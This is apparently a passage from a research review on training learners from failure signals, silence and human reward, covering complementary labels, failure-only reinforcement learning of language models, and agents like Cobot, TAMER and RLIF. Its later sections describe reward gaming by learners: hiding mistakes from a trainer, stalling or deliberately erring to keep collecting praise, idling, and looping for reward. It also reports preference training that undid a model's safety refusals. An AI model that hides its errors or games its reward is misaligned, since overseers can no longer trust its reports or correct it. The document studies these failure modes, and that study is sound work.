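Ishida and colleagues turn this into a training method. They prove that, for suitable loss functions, a learner can estimate its ordinary error rate without bias from complementary labels alone. The estimate multiplies by *K* − 1, which also magnifies the noise. Their bound on the learner's excess error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as with ordinary labels, but one of its terms grows in proportion to *K* − 1. If the number of classes rises from three to ten, the learner needs about 20 times as much data to keep that term constant.

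A simple linear classifier trained with the method on handwritten digits, using 500 images per class, reached about 95% accuracy with three digits and between 56% and 59% with all ten. Some of this drop would occur with any kind of label, because ten digits are harder to tell apart than three. Still, 56% is far better than the 10% expected from guessing, even though the classifier was never told which digit any image showed.

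The method depends heavily on how workers choose which wrong class to name. If they pick the most obviously wrong one, few will label a 4 as "not a 9", and the learner will take the shortage of those labels as evidence that many 4s are 9s.

Later researchers let workers deny more than one class. In *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019) found that treating all the denials for a picture together works better than splitting them into separate labels. Each denial gives more information than the one before because fewer classes remain. With ten classes, the first denial gives 0.15 bits and the ninth gives a full bit. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) allows any number of denials, including none, and treats a picture with none as unlabelled data.

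### Apple tasting

Sometimes the learner causes the silence. For example, someone sorting apples by appearance either tastes each apple or sends it to market. Tasting a good apple is a mistake because it can no longer be sold. Sending a bad apple to market is also a mistake, but the sorter never finds out. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) credits this problem to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, and *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) mentions spam filtering as a practical case. A filter that learns only about the messages somebody opens has the same problem.

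The sorter has to waste some apples to learn anything. Suppose 10,000 apples arrive, all apples of a variety are alike, and at most one variety is bad. With full feedback, the sorter could send every apple to market until one turned out to be bad, then reject that variety, making at most one mistake. Without full feedback, a sorter who never tastes might send 10,000 bad apples to market, while one who tastes every new variety immediately might waste 10,000 good apples if each is a different variety.

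A compromise is to taste each variety once, when its hundredth apple arrives. At most 100 varieties can reach a hundredth apple, so the sorter wastes at most 100 good apples. At most 99 bad ones reach the market before the sorter catches the bad variety, for a total of fewer than 200 mistakes. For *T* apples, the same approach gives about 2√*T* mistakes, so the sorter's error rate shrinks towards zero as more apples arrive, which counts as learning under the definition in *Apple Tasting* (2023).

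The compromise uses no randomness, and for a long time nobody knew whether such a method could work except in special cases. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that it can for every collection of rules learnable with full feedback.

A learner that doesn't taste an apple gets no feedback, whether the apple was good or bad, so it learns nothing about the apple's quality. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), where the learner chooses the order of the items, it records a star for each such round instead of a label. If it recorded "good", it would be treating its own decision as evidence.

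Punishment can leave a learner in this position. The driving pupil who stops using the side street gets no more feedback about it, so nothing will correct her.

### Examples the trainer could have given but didn't

Gold's trainer can hold back an example for as long as she likes. If she instead picks examples at random from the target set, an example's absence becomes evidence that it is not in the set.

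Suppose the target is either {1, …, 10} or {1, …, 100}, and the learner sees 3, 7 and 9. Both sets contain all three numbers. But the chance of drawing any particular number is 1 in 10 from the small set and 1 in 100 from the large one. Three draws therefore favour the small set by

(1/10)³ / (1/100)³ = 1,000 to 1.

Psychologists call this the *size principle*. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) includes it in a Bayesian account of how people generalise from a few examples. The preference for smaller sets comes from the likelihood, so the learner doesn't need a prior that favours them. If the target were {1, …, 100}, three random examples would all be 10 or less only one time in a thousand.

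The principle fails if somebody gathered the examples without regard to the target. Suppose a passer-by draws three numbers from 1 to 100 and the trainer confirms that each is in the set. The draw was equally likely whichever set was the target, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. But they rise to about 500 to 1 even if the learner thinks there is only a 50% chance that the trainer picked the examples from the target.

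People are only partly sensitive to this. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested whether people follow the size principle when judging which other things share a property. They followed it more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the set in question, but not consistently.

The same reasoning applies to "no". If a trainer picks three examples at random from the things she forbids and they all involve the kitchen, the learner has good reason to think the living room is allowed. But when she only reacts to what the learner does, the learner's actions determine the examples. Three "no"s in the kitchen may then mean only that the learner has spent all its time there.

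## The case that failure signals are enough for a capable model

Ruling out one answer helps a learner more when it has a few likely options than when it has a thousand equally likely ones. A language model is rarely in the second situation, because it has already learned from a huge amount of text before anyone corrects it, and for many questions it puts most of its probability on a few sensible answers. Some researchers conclude that such a model needs little more than to be told what it got wrong.

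### Why prohibitions might be easier to teach than preferences

Cheng makes the most general argument. Which of two responses an annotator should prefer depends on how much detail the reader wants. That depends on what the reader already knows, which also affects what counts as concise. Cheng calls these criteria "continuously coupled" and concludes that no finite set of comparisons can capture them. Comparisons can also conflict, because a response that is better for an expert may be worse for a beginner.

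Cheng argues that errors don't have these problems. A response that names the wrong capital of Germany will still be wrong in the next conversation, so a trainer can keep adding to a list of errors. He compares this to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a universal claim but no number of confirming cases proves it.

The comparison with Popper suits aims that are universal claims, such as "This model never reveals private data," which one leak refutes. It suits "The answer to this problem is 42" less well, because a single check can confirm that claim as well as refute it.

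Cheng's main example of how preferences can cause harm is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Annotators sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them to one that is correct, and training on their choices strengthens the tendency. Cheng would ask annotators what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better. That might help, although an annotator who dislikes being contradicted could report the contradiction as an error.

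He accepts that prohibitions may not work for aims such as helpfulness and tone, so he would keep preference learning for those and use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. He offers no new experiments, and his claim that prohibitions converge on acceptable behaviour is informal. He doesn't say how many prohibitions are needed, and his argument depends heavily on the prior, meaning the model's existing ability to produce something good from whatever the prohibitions still allow.

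### Training on wrong answers alone

The main experiment behind this position is by Zhu and colleagues. They trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. One version of the training updated the model only on wrong answers, and another only on right answers. For comparison, they also trained with PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that learn from both.

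They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. To estimate it, they drew *n* answers to each problem, counted the *c* right ones, and calculated the chance that *k* of those answers, picked at random, would include a right one:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is on a single attempt. With a large *k*, the score shows whether the model can find a right answer at all. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder competition with 30 problems.

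| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 16 | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 16 | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 26.6 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |

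On MATH, failure-only training raised the single-attempt score by 12.5 points, almost as much as the 13.4 points from PPO. Success-only training did nearly as well on a single attempt, but with many attempts the model did worse than it had before training because its answers had become too similar. On AIME with 256 attempts, the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is only two problems, so it is limited evidence.

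With 256 attempts, the untrained model and the model trained only on failure signals both solved 96.9% of the MATH problems. Training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Zhu and colleagues describe this effect as refining existing knowledge without adding new behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B support this. The model has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. They trained it with this mode off. After failure-only training, it solved 94.0% of MATH problems on a single attempt, close to the 94.5% that the original model solved with thinking mode on. Success-only training gave no improvement. The model clearly had the ability before training, and penalties were enough to bring it out.

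The checker in this experiment judged every answer, so the results don't cover trainers who miss many mistakes.

### Where the freed probability goes

A language model gives each possible output *j* a score *z*ⱼ and turns the scores into probabilities, with

*p*ⱼ = e^(*z*ⱼ) / (sum of e^(*z*) over all outputs).

This formula is called the *softmax*. When the trainer penalises output *i*, training changes each score by

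*p*ⱼ − 1 if *j* = *i*, and *p*ⱼ otherwise,

multiplied by a step size. Every output except the penalised one gets a higher score, and the likeliest outputs gain most. (Zhu and colleagues also multiply each change by the probability of the penalised output, which affects the size of the update but not its direction.)

The next table applies this to four outputs, with a step size of 1.

| Output | Before | After penalising the first | After penalising the fourth |
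|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Suppose the trainer penalises the first output. If the second output is the right answer, this one penalty makes it the model's most likely response. If the fourth is the right answer, its probability rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The penalty raises the odds of the second output over the fourth from 30:1 to about 40:1, which exaggerates the model's prior preference for the second. A learner that only ruled out the first output would leave those odds unchanged.

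Repeated penalties can still uncover an unlikely right answer. Suppose three wrong outputs share 99% of the probability equally, the right one has 1%, and the trainer penalises every wrong output once per round. The right answer reaches only 1.6% after 10 rounds and 4% after 20, but about 71% after 28. If it had started at 0.01%, getting that high would have taken about 2,500 rounds. A real model also has an enormous number of unlikely outputs, nearly all wrong, and the penalties make these more likely too.

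Success-only training also has trouble with unlikely right answers. Zhu and colleagues define its aim as raising the total probability of right answers, and the aim of failure-only training as lowering the total probability of wrong ones. These totals add up to one, so the two aims are identical. If the model could learn from every possible answer at once, each weighted by its probability, both methods would change it in exactly the same way.

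Success-only and failure-only training differ in practice because the model learns from a small sample. If the right answer has a 1% chance, a set of eight attempts will include it only about 8% of the time. Success-only training does nothing until the right answer appears, and then takes a large step. Praising the fourth output in the table once would raise its probability from 1% to 3.8%. Failure-only training updates the model every time, but it mostly moves probability from one wrong answer to another, and the small push towards the right answer can get lost. If the model is already good at the task, success-only training strengthens whichever right answers happened to come up at the expense of those that didn't, which would explain why the model's answers became too similar.

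The last column of the table shows what happens when the trainer penalises an output that was already unlikely. The second and third outputs lose probability although the trainer didn't penalise them, and the first gains. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They use it to explain why even preferred answers can become less likely after too much direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, finds that the effect occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one the model was already unlikely to give.

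Failure-only training should suffer less from squeezing because it penalises answers the model has just given, which tend to be likely. But some of the tokens (words or parts of words) in those answers may have been unlikely. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adjusted how heavily training penalised different tokens in wrong answers. Heavier penalties on likely tokens made the model's output more varied, and heavier penalties on unlikely tokens made it less varied, as in the table.

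In experiments with DPO, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) found that models learned more from plausible wrong answers, such as a coherent argument that applies the wrong theorem, than from obviously flawed ones.

The arithmetic so far treats each output as separate, but in a neural network, similar outputs depend on shared parameters, so making one less likely can make others less likely too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train small models to prefer "No" to "Never". In one model, OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while "Yes" became more likely. The update depends on how the model's internal representations of the two words differ. Much of what "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

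Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*, and it can undo safety training. When they trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate did not drop when they left out the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations inside the model.

These experiments used pairs of answers, so they don't show that failure-only training has the same effect. They still expose a gap in Cheng's argument. Adding a prohibition to a written list never permits something the list already forbids, but training a network to follow the new prohibition may make another forbidden response more likely.

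### When the model starts out bad at the task

If failure-only training works by drawing on the prior, it should fail when the prior is poor. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the DAPO algorithm to train each model on failures only, on successes only, and on both. The tests included MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and SynLogic, a collection of computer-generated logic puzzles that both models were very bad at. The table shows the models' scores in per cent.

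| Model and test | Before training | Failures only | Successes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On mathematics, failure-only training gave Qwen 92% of the improvement it got from full feedback. On the puzzles, it improved neither model. Both models could learn the puzzles, since they improved a lot with full feedback, and success-only training achieved more than half of that improvement. Failure signals carry very little information when nearly every attempt is wrong.

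The failure-only models may have had too little feedback to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation for their results. DAPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question, so a question on which every attempt fails produces no update. Wu and colleagues apparently kept this feature in their failure-only training, whereas Zhu and colleagues switched off the equivalent step. But the success-only models faced the same restriction and still learned.

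The success on mathematics also needs some caution. When Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen at random, its MATH500 score still rose from 40.8 to 57.5. That is 60% of the gain from failure-only training, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Random rewards lowered Llama's score from 32.5 to 26.8, so its 4.4-point gain from failure-only training, though much smaller than Qwen's, may be better evidence that the penalties themselves taught something.

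Qwen may also have seen some of the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues don't think this explains the results, because failure-only training also helped on tasks where they found no sign of earlier exposure. For example, it raised Llama's score on the "Operation" tasks of the KOR-Bench benchmark from 60.4 to 67.2.

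The paper concludes that failure-only training works when the model is already good at the task, as measured by its pass@k before training. This rule is useful but rough. Llama, which the paper classes as weak at mathematics, improved slightly more from failures than from successes. Qwen is classed as strong on KOR-Bench's "Counterfactual" tasks, but failure-only training raised its score there only from 17.2 to 36.8, while full feedback raised it to 79.6.

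### Capable models can also get worse

A good prior doesn't guarantee that failure-only training will work. Tang and colleagues tried it on three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, but less than with full feedback. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got worse, although it was the strongest of the three at mathematics. After ordinary training with GRPO, it solved 59.4% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 26.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

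Tang and colleagues think the garbled text appears because penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens, and some of that probability ends up on irrelevant ones. In the four-output example, the output that starts at 1% could as easily be gibberish as the right answer. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline when failure-only training continued for hundreds of updates.

Success-only training isn't safe either. It harmed the DeepSeek model and led Qwen3-8B-Base to guess answers without working them out. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) reports that a half-billion-parameter model collapsed into very short, useless outputs within the first 20 steps.

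Zhu and colleagues avoided the late decline by also training on right answers, at a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. This version matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with a single attempt and scored 96.7% with 256 attempts. Tang and colleagues got their best results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones.

Tang and colleagues also found that failure-only training made responses longer and success-only training made them shorter, which fits poorly with one of Cheng's predictions. He expects more capable models to give shorter, denser responses because they have learned more about what not to say. Cheng was comparing models of different ability, so the finding doesn't test his prediction directly, but it suggests that penalising mistakes doesn't by itself teach a model to leave things out.

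Xu and colleagues tried to make failure-only training more stable by reducing the penalties on problems where few of the model's attempts passed the check. If three of sixteen attempts pass, each wrong answer gets three sixteenths of the usual penalty, and if none pass, the problem has no effect on training. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, using a few public tests that catch many but not all bugs, and tested it on three sets of new problems. Before this training, the model solved an average of 32.8% with 16 attempts per problem. Ordinary failure-only training raised this to 38.7%, and the new method raised it to 41.4%.

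The benefit depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. On a benchmark called CodeContests, Xu and colleagues measured these success rates, in per cent:

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| Both (GRPO) | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

The GRPO model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, but the other model is more useful to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and reliably pick out the right one.

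With 512 attempts, the model trained by Xu and colleagues solved 40 problems that the untrained model never solved. They take this as evidence that training gave the model new abilities, which would go further than the refinement Zhu and colleagues describe. But their sampling method excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so it may have prevented the untrained model from producing some solutions to which it assigned a small probability.

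Penalising a whole answer is also wasteful if most of its steps were right. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proposes finding the first wrong step, rewarding the steps before it and penalising only the error. The model can then learn something useful even when all its final answers are wrong. However, the method needs a judge that can check individual steps, and because it rewards the correct ones, it doesn't rely on failures alone.

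All the failure-only experiments described here used models with four to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so they don't show how well the method would work on the most capable models.

### Whether the other methods use failures alone

Cheng cites several other methods as evidence that negative signals are enough, but some of them use more than failures. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), for example, learns from individual responses rather than pairs, but it needs responses that people have labelled desirable as well as ones they have labelled undesirable.

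Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) needs only examples of what the model should stop producing. Its purpose is to make a model forget something, such as a set of facts, while keeping its other abilities. It does this by comparing the model with a frozen copy from before the training. Xu and colleagues give the formula, from which the strength of the penalty works out as

2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β),

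where *r* is the response's current probability divided by its probability in the frozen copy, and β controls how quickly the penalty fades. At the start *r* is 1, so the strength is 1. If β is 1, the strength falls to 0.18 once the response is ten times less likely than before. The frozen copy thus tells the method when to ease off, which a plain "no" doesn't. NPO is good evidence that penalties can remove unwanted behaviour, but it says less about whether they can teach a model what to do instead.

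Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) is the closest of the three to failure-only training. Cheng describes it as learning only from responses that people rejected.

Cheng also points to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles. He describes these principles as mostly prohibitions. But the revised responses also show the model better alternatives, so the training signal is not purely negative.

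Anthropic has since moved away from a list of standalone principles. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Cheng recommends a similar division, with strict prohibitions for some aims and a different approach for the rest. An explanation can guide a model in situations that no rule covers, where a model given only a list of prohibitions would have to rely on its prior.

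## Reading feedback as reward and silence as zero

Designers can score a person's reactions the way they score a language model's automatically checked answers. Praise counts as +1, punishment as −1, and the learner looks for the behaviour with the highest total or average. But an automatic checker marks every answer, while a person often doesn't react, so the designer also needs a rule for silence, and the obvious one is to record a 0.

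### Cobot and TAMER

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that joined conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two people to each other or staying quiet. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it, and Cobot credited the feedback to its latest action. Virtual hugs and spankings also counted as feedback, but carried less weight. Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined them according to who was in the room, so that one keen trainer couldn't dominate.

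Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and only about one in twenty got any feedback. Most of the 254 people who trained it gave too little for it to learn much. But one user, who responded 594 times, taught it to choose "roll calls", a local word game, 99% of the time. Another responded only 69 times and raised the probability of her favourite action from 11% to 38%.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, instead used a framework called TAMER. The learner predicts the signal the trainer would give each possible action and takes the action with the highest predicted signal. When a signal arrives, the learner corrects its prediction by a fraction of the error. If it predicted 0.2, received praise worth 1 and corrected a tenth of the error, its new prediction would be 0.28.

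Most reinforcement learners, programs that learn from numerical rewards, add up all the reward they expect in the future. TAMER considers only the trainer's next signal. Knox and Stone reason that a trainer has already thought about where an action leads when she judges it, so the learner doesn't have to. This avoids the hard problem of working out which of many past actions earned a late reward. When actions come several times a second, TAMER allows for reaction time by spreading each signal over recent actions, leaving out those from the last 0.2 seconds because nobody reacts that fast.

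The main argument for these methods is that they require little of the trainer or the designer. The trainer judges the agent's behavior by pressing one of two buttons, and doesn't have to write a program or demonstrate the task. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) write in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that "everyone's a critic". The designer doesn't need a formula for good performance, and can use the same short algorithm for very different tasks.

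The approach also works. Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER to play Tetris. Each person trained two learners for practice and then a third. These third learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. The quickest of the other methods in the comparison cleared about 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Knox and Stone mention a variant that reached about 42 lines in its third game, but it soon got worse. TAMER learned quickly but was far from the best player. A genetic algorithm averaged 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, although it learned nothing in the first 500.

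In a second task, a car had to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the fifteen who had one.

### Skipping silence or recording a zero

Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further. TAMER makes no update when there is no signal. Knox and Stone explain that a trainer who gives no signal may not be paying attention, or may have left because she was satisfied.

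Loftin and colleagues describe Cobot as treating silence as a reward of zero. They built two simple learners to represent these approaches. Both keep an average score for every action in every situation, start each average at zero and choose the action with the highest one. One learner leaves silent trials out of the average, and the other counts them as zeros. (In user studies, neither did as well as a learner that treated each signal as evidence of which action the trainer wanted.)

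Counting silence as zero can make a learner forget what it has learned. Suppose a trainer wants a robot dog to touch a circle on a wall, a task Knox and colleagues use as an example with a real dog. She praises the robot the first three times it walks up to the wall, then raises her standards and punishes it the next time it stops there. If praise counts as 1 and punishment as −1, walking up averages (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. The robot then touches the circle four times and gets praise each time, so touching averages 1. The trainer is satisfied and stops responding. If the robot counts silence as zero, the average for touching after *n* silent trials is 4/(4 + *n*), which is lower than the average for walking up once *n* exceeds 4.

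| Silent trials | Touching, if silence counts as zero | Touching, if the robot skips silence | Walking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

After the fifth silence, the robot that records zeros goes back to just walking up to the wall, although nobody objected when it touched the circle. If the trainer is still there, she can punish it, and it will touch the circle again. If she has left, both averages keep shrinking, and the robot ends up spending about a third of its time on the wrong action.

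Giving silence a different score doesn't solve the problem. Loftin and colleagues point out that a positive score for silence would still lower the average of an action that used to earn praise, as long as praise is worth more. With silence at +0.5, the average for touching would fall towards 0.5, the same as for walking up.

The harm from a zero reward also depends on the algorithm. The simplest policy-gradient methods change the policy in proportion to the reward, so a reward of zero leaves it unchanged. Cobot, which used a more elaborate method from this family, learned to favour roll calls for its most active trainer even though that user's feedback became less frequent over time.

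### Whether zero is good news or bad news

Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, ask what a learner should do after a reward of zero. Zero is better than −1, which is a reason to repeat the action, but worse than +1, which is a reason to try something else. The values of the other rewards are also hard to choose. If a trainer can say "ok" or "good", the designer has no basis for deciding whether "good" should be worth 3 times as much as "ok" or 17 times.

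If a learner averages the feedback for each action and counts silence as zero, each silence moves the average closer to zero. Silence therefore counts against actions the trainer has praised and in favour of actions she has punished. An action that she punished four times has an average of −1. Four silences raise it to −0.5, and eight more raise it to −0.25, although she may dislike the action as much as ever.

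If the trainer only punishes, zero is the best score an action can get. For example, the learner with four possible actions hears "no" to A and C, gets silence after B and never tries D. A and C average −1, while B and D are both at zero. The learner avoids A and C, but it rates B no higher than D, even though it tried B and wasn't punished.

If the trainer only praises, zero is the worst score available, but the learner still rates an action that got silence as highly as one it has never tried. If untried actions started at +1 instead of zero, silence would lower an action's score, and the learner would move on to an untried one. If they started at −1, the learner would stick with the first action that got silence. A designer who picks a starting value is therefore also deciding how the learner responds to silence, perhaps without realising it.

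### Collecting reward without doing the task

A learner that plans ahead to maximise its total reward may do so in ways that have little to do with what the trainer wants. If the trainer only punishes, the highest possible total is zero, and the learner can often get it by staying idle.

A learner that counts each punishment as −1 and silence as zero may also gain by ending the task early. Suppose a cleaning robot needs 20 steps to clean a room and its owner punishes one step in ten. The robot loses 2 points on average by cleaning the room. If it drives straight back to its charger and she punishes it once for quitting, it loses only 1. This incentive to finish early can be useful when the only way to end the task is to succeed. Knox and Stone scored the car in the valley at −1 for every time step, so the car that got out fastest had the best total.

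Praise can make a learner avoid finishing a task. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed that people tend to give more positive than negative reward. They found that this can lead to "positive circuits", in which a learner that weights future reward heavily keeps repeating a loop of actions to collect praise.

For example, suppose a learner is two steps from its goal. It gets +1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back, and the task ends at the goal. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Going straight to the goal is worth 1 + γ, while stepping forward and back forever is worth

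1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

If γ is 0.9, going back and forth is worth 5.3 and finishing is worth 1.9. If γ is 0.5, going back and forth is worth 1.3 and finishing is worth 1.5, so finishing is better. TAMER in effect sets γ to zero, so it would always step forward.

A learner can also gain by hiding its mistakes. Cederborg and Oudeyer note that revealing a possible mistake may lower the learner's expected score, even though it makes the trainer's judgement more accurate. Suppose a robot sometimes chips a plate. Its owner always says "no" when the robot leaves the chipped plate on the table, but she finds it only one time in five when the robot puts it at the back of a cupboard. If "no" counts as −1 and silence as zero, leaving the plate out scores −1 and hiding it averages −0.2, so the robot learns to hide it.

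Skipping silent trials would remove this incentive. The robot would then count only the times when she found the plate, and both options would average −1. But if she never found a hidden plate, hiding would stay at its starting value of zero and would again look better.

Cederborg and Oudeyer also describe a trainer who gives more praise than punishment and stops responding once the learner does the task correctly. A learner that maximizes reward may then do better by learning slowly. Suppose the trainer gives 1 point for each correct action, takes away 1 for each mistake, and stops after five correct actions in a row. A learner that gets everything right earns 5 points in total. A learner that makes a deliberate mistake after every four correct actions earns 3 points per round of five, or 60 points over 100 trials.

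Cobot's users behaved rather like this trainer. The average reward they gave it fell over the five months. Some may have become bored, but Isbell and colleagues also found that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. They concluded that average reward was a poor measure of Cobot's success. They don't report any stalling, which would have been hard for Cobot to do on purpose because it had no direct measure of user satisfaction.

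### Learning from human takeovers

Despite these problems, a learner can do very well by treating interventions as negative reward and everything else as zero. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots under a supervisor who could take over the controls at any time. The step just before a takeover scored −1, every other step scored 0, and the robot used reinforcement learning to make takeovers as rare as possible.

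Earlier methods such as DAgger have the robot copy the supervisor's corrections, which works well only if the corrections are good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who takes over and slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied her would learn to slam on the brakes, while a car that tried to avoid takeovers could learn to stay out of such situations.

They first tested the method in simulations, with software as the supervisor. The supervisor took control 95% of the time when its own action was clearly better in the long run than the robot's, and 5% of the time otherwise. Silence was therefore 19 times as likely after an acceptable action as after a poor one, so treating it as a good sign was reasonable. For comparison, they tried takeovers at random moments. The table shows the results for a simulated two-legged walker, scaled so that a reference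 expert scores 100.

| Supervisor's own score | Takeovers after poor actions | Random takeovers | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 112.7 |
| About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 69.7 |
| About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 20.1 |

The robot learned to walk far better than its supervisor when the supervisor walked badly but could recognise a poor action. It also did well when a skilled supervisor took over at random, although the timing of those takeovers carried no information. In that case, it probably learned from the supervisor's own actions, which were part of its training data.

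The walker also started with ten recordings of expert walking, with every step given a reward of zero, the highest available. Copying recordings like these without any takeovers gave a performance score of only 44.5, so the recordings can't explain the whole result. But they gave the walker examples of what to do, so it wasn't learning from takeovers alone.

The supervisor's judgement was crucial. When Luo and colleagues kept the supervisor that scored about 20 but based its takeovers on much poorer judgement, the robot's score fell from 102.9 to 33.6.

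They then gave a real robot arm five imperfect demonstrations of each of two tasks and had a person supervise it as it learned. After 20 minutes, including pauses and resets, it fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. The supervisor may act according to one policy and judge the robot by another, better one. The shortfall is at most the shortfall of the better of these two policies, plus

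δε / (1 − γ).

Here δ is how much worse the robot's action must be than the supervisor's to prompt a takeover, and ε measures how often the robot's choices differ from the supervisor's. In the simulations γ was 0.99, so dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the effect of δ by 100. If δ is 0.01 and the robot always chooses differently, the extra loss could reach 1 point, out of a possible total of 100 in the model. The proof assumes that takeovers are more likely after poor actions than after acceptable ones, and that the supervisor's own actions would count as acceptable.

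The method also depends on what the supervisor considers a poor action. In the simulations, she compared the long-term value of the robot's action with the value of her own, so she would usually take over from a robot that stood still when it should have been moving. If she stepped in only to prevent damage, an arm that hung motionless above the hole would get a perfect score. She also has to watch the whole time, because the robot gets the same zero for a mistake she misses as for a good action.

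A learner gains nothing by stalling here, because silence is already the best score. As the simulated robots improved, takeovers became rarer and the robots' scores rose, whereas Cobot's average reward fell as it learned what its users liked. Mistakes were probably hard to hide too, since the real arm worked in full view and each attempt lasted at most five seconds.

Planning ahead can lead a learner into positive circuits, but it is useful in this setting. The real arm received ten commands a second, so a person who needs at least 0.2 seconds to react would take control at least two steps after the mistake. The −1 would then apply to a later step that may have been harmless. Because the robot accounts for future penalties, it can also learn to avoid the earlier mistake.

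## Reading feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer

The robots that learned from takeovers could treat silence as a sign that they were doing well, because their supervisor rarely stepped in unless something was going wrong. But Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, point out that when a dog trainer gives neither a treat nor a "no", the silence might mean "try something else" or "keep going", depending on the trainer. Any fixed score for silence will therefore be wrong for one of these trainers.

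A learner can instead treat every reaction, including silence, as evidence about the target policy. It compares how likely its trainer is to react that way to a right action with how likely she is to react that way to a wrong one. This learner has no score to maximise, so it gains nothing by stalling or hiding a chipped plate. But it needs to know or find out how its trainer behaves.

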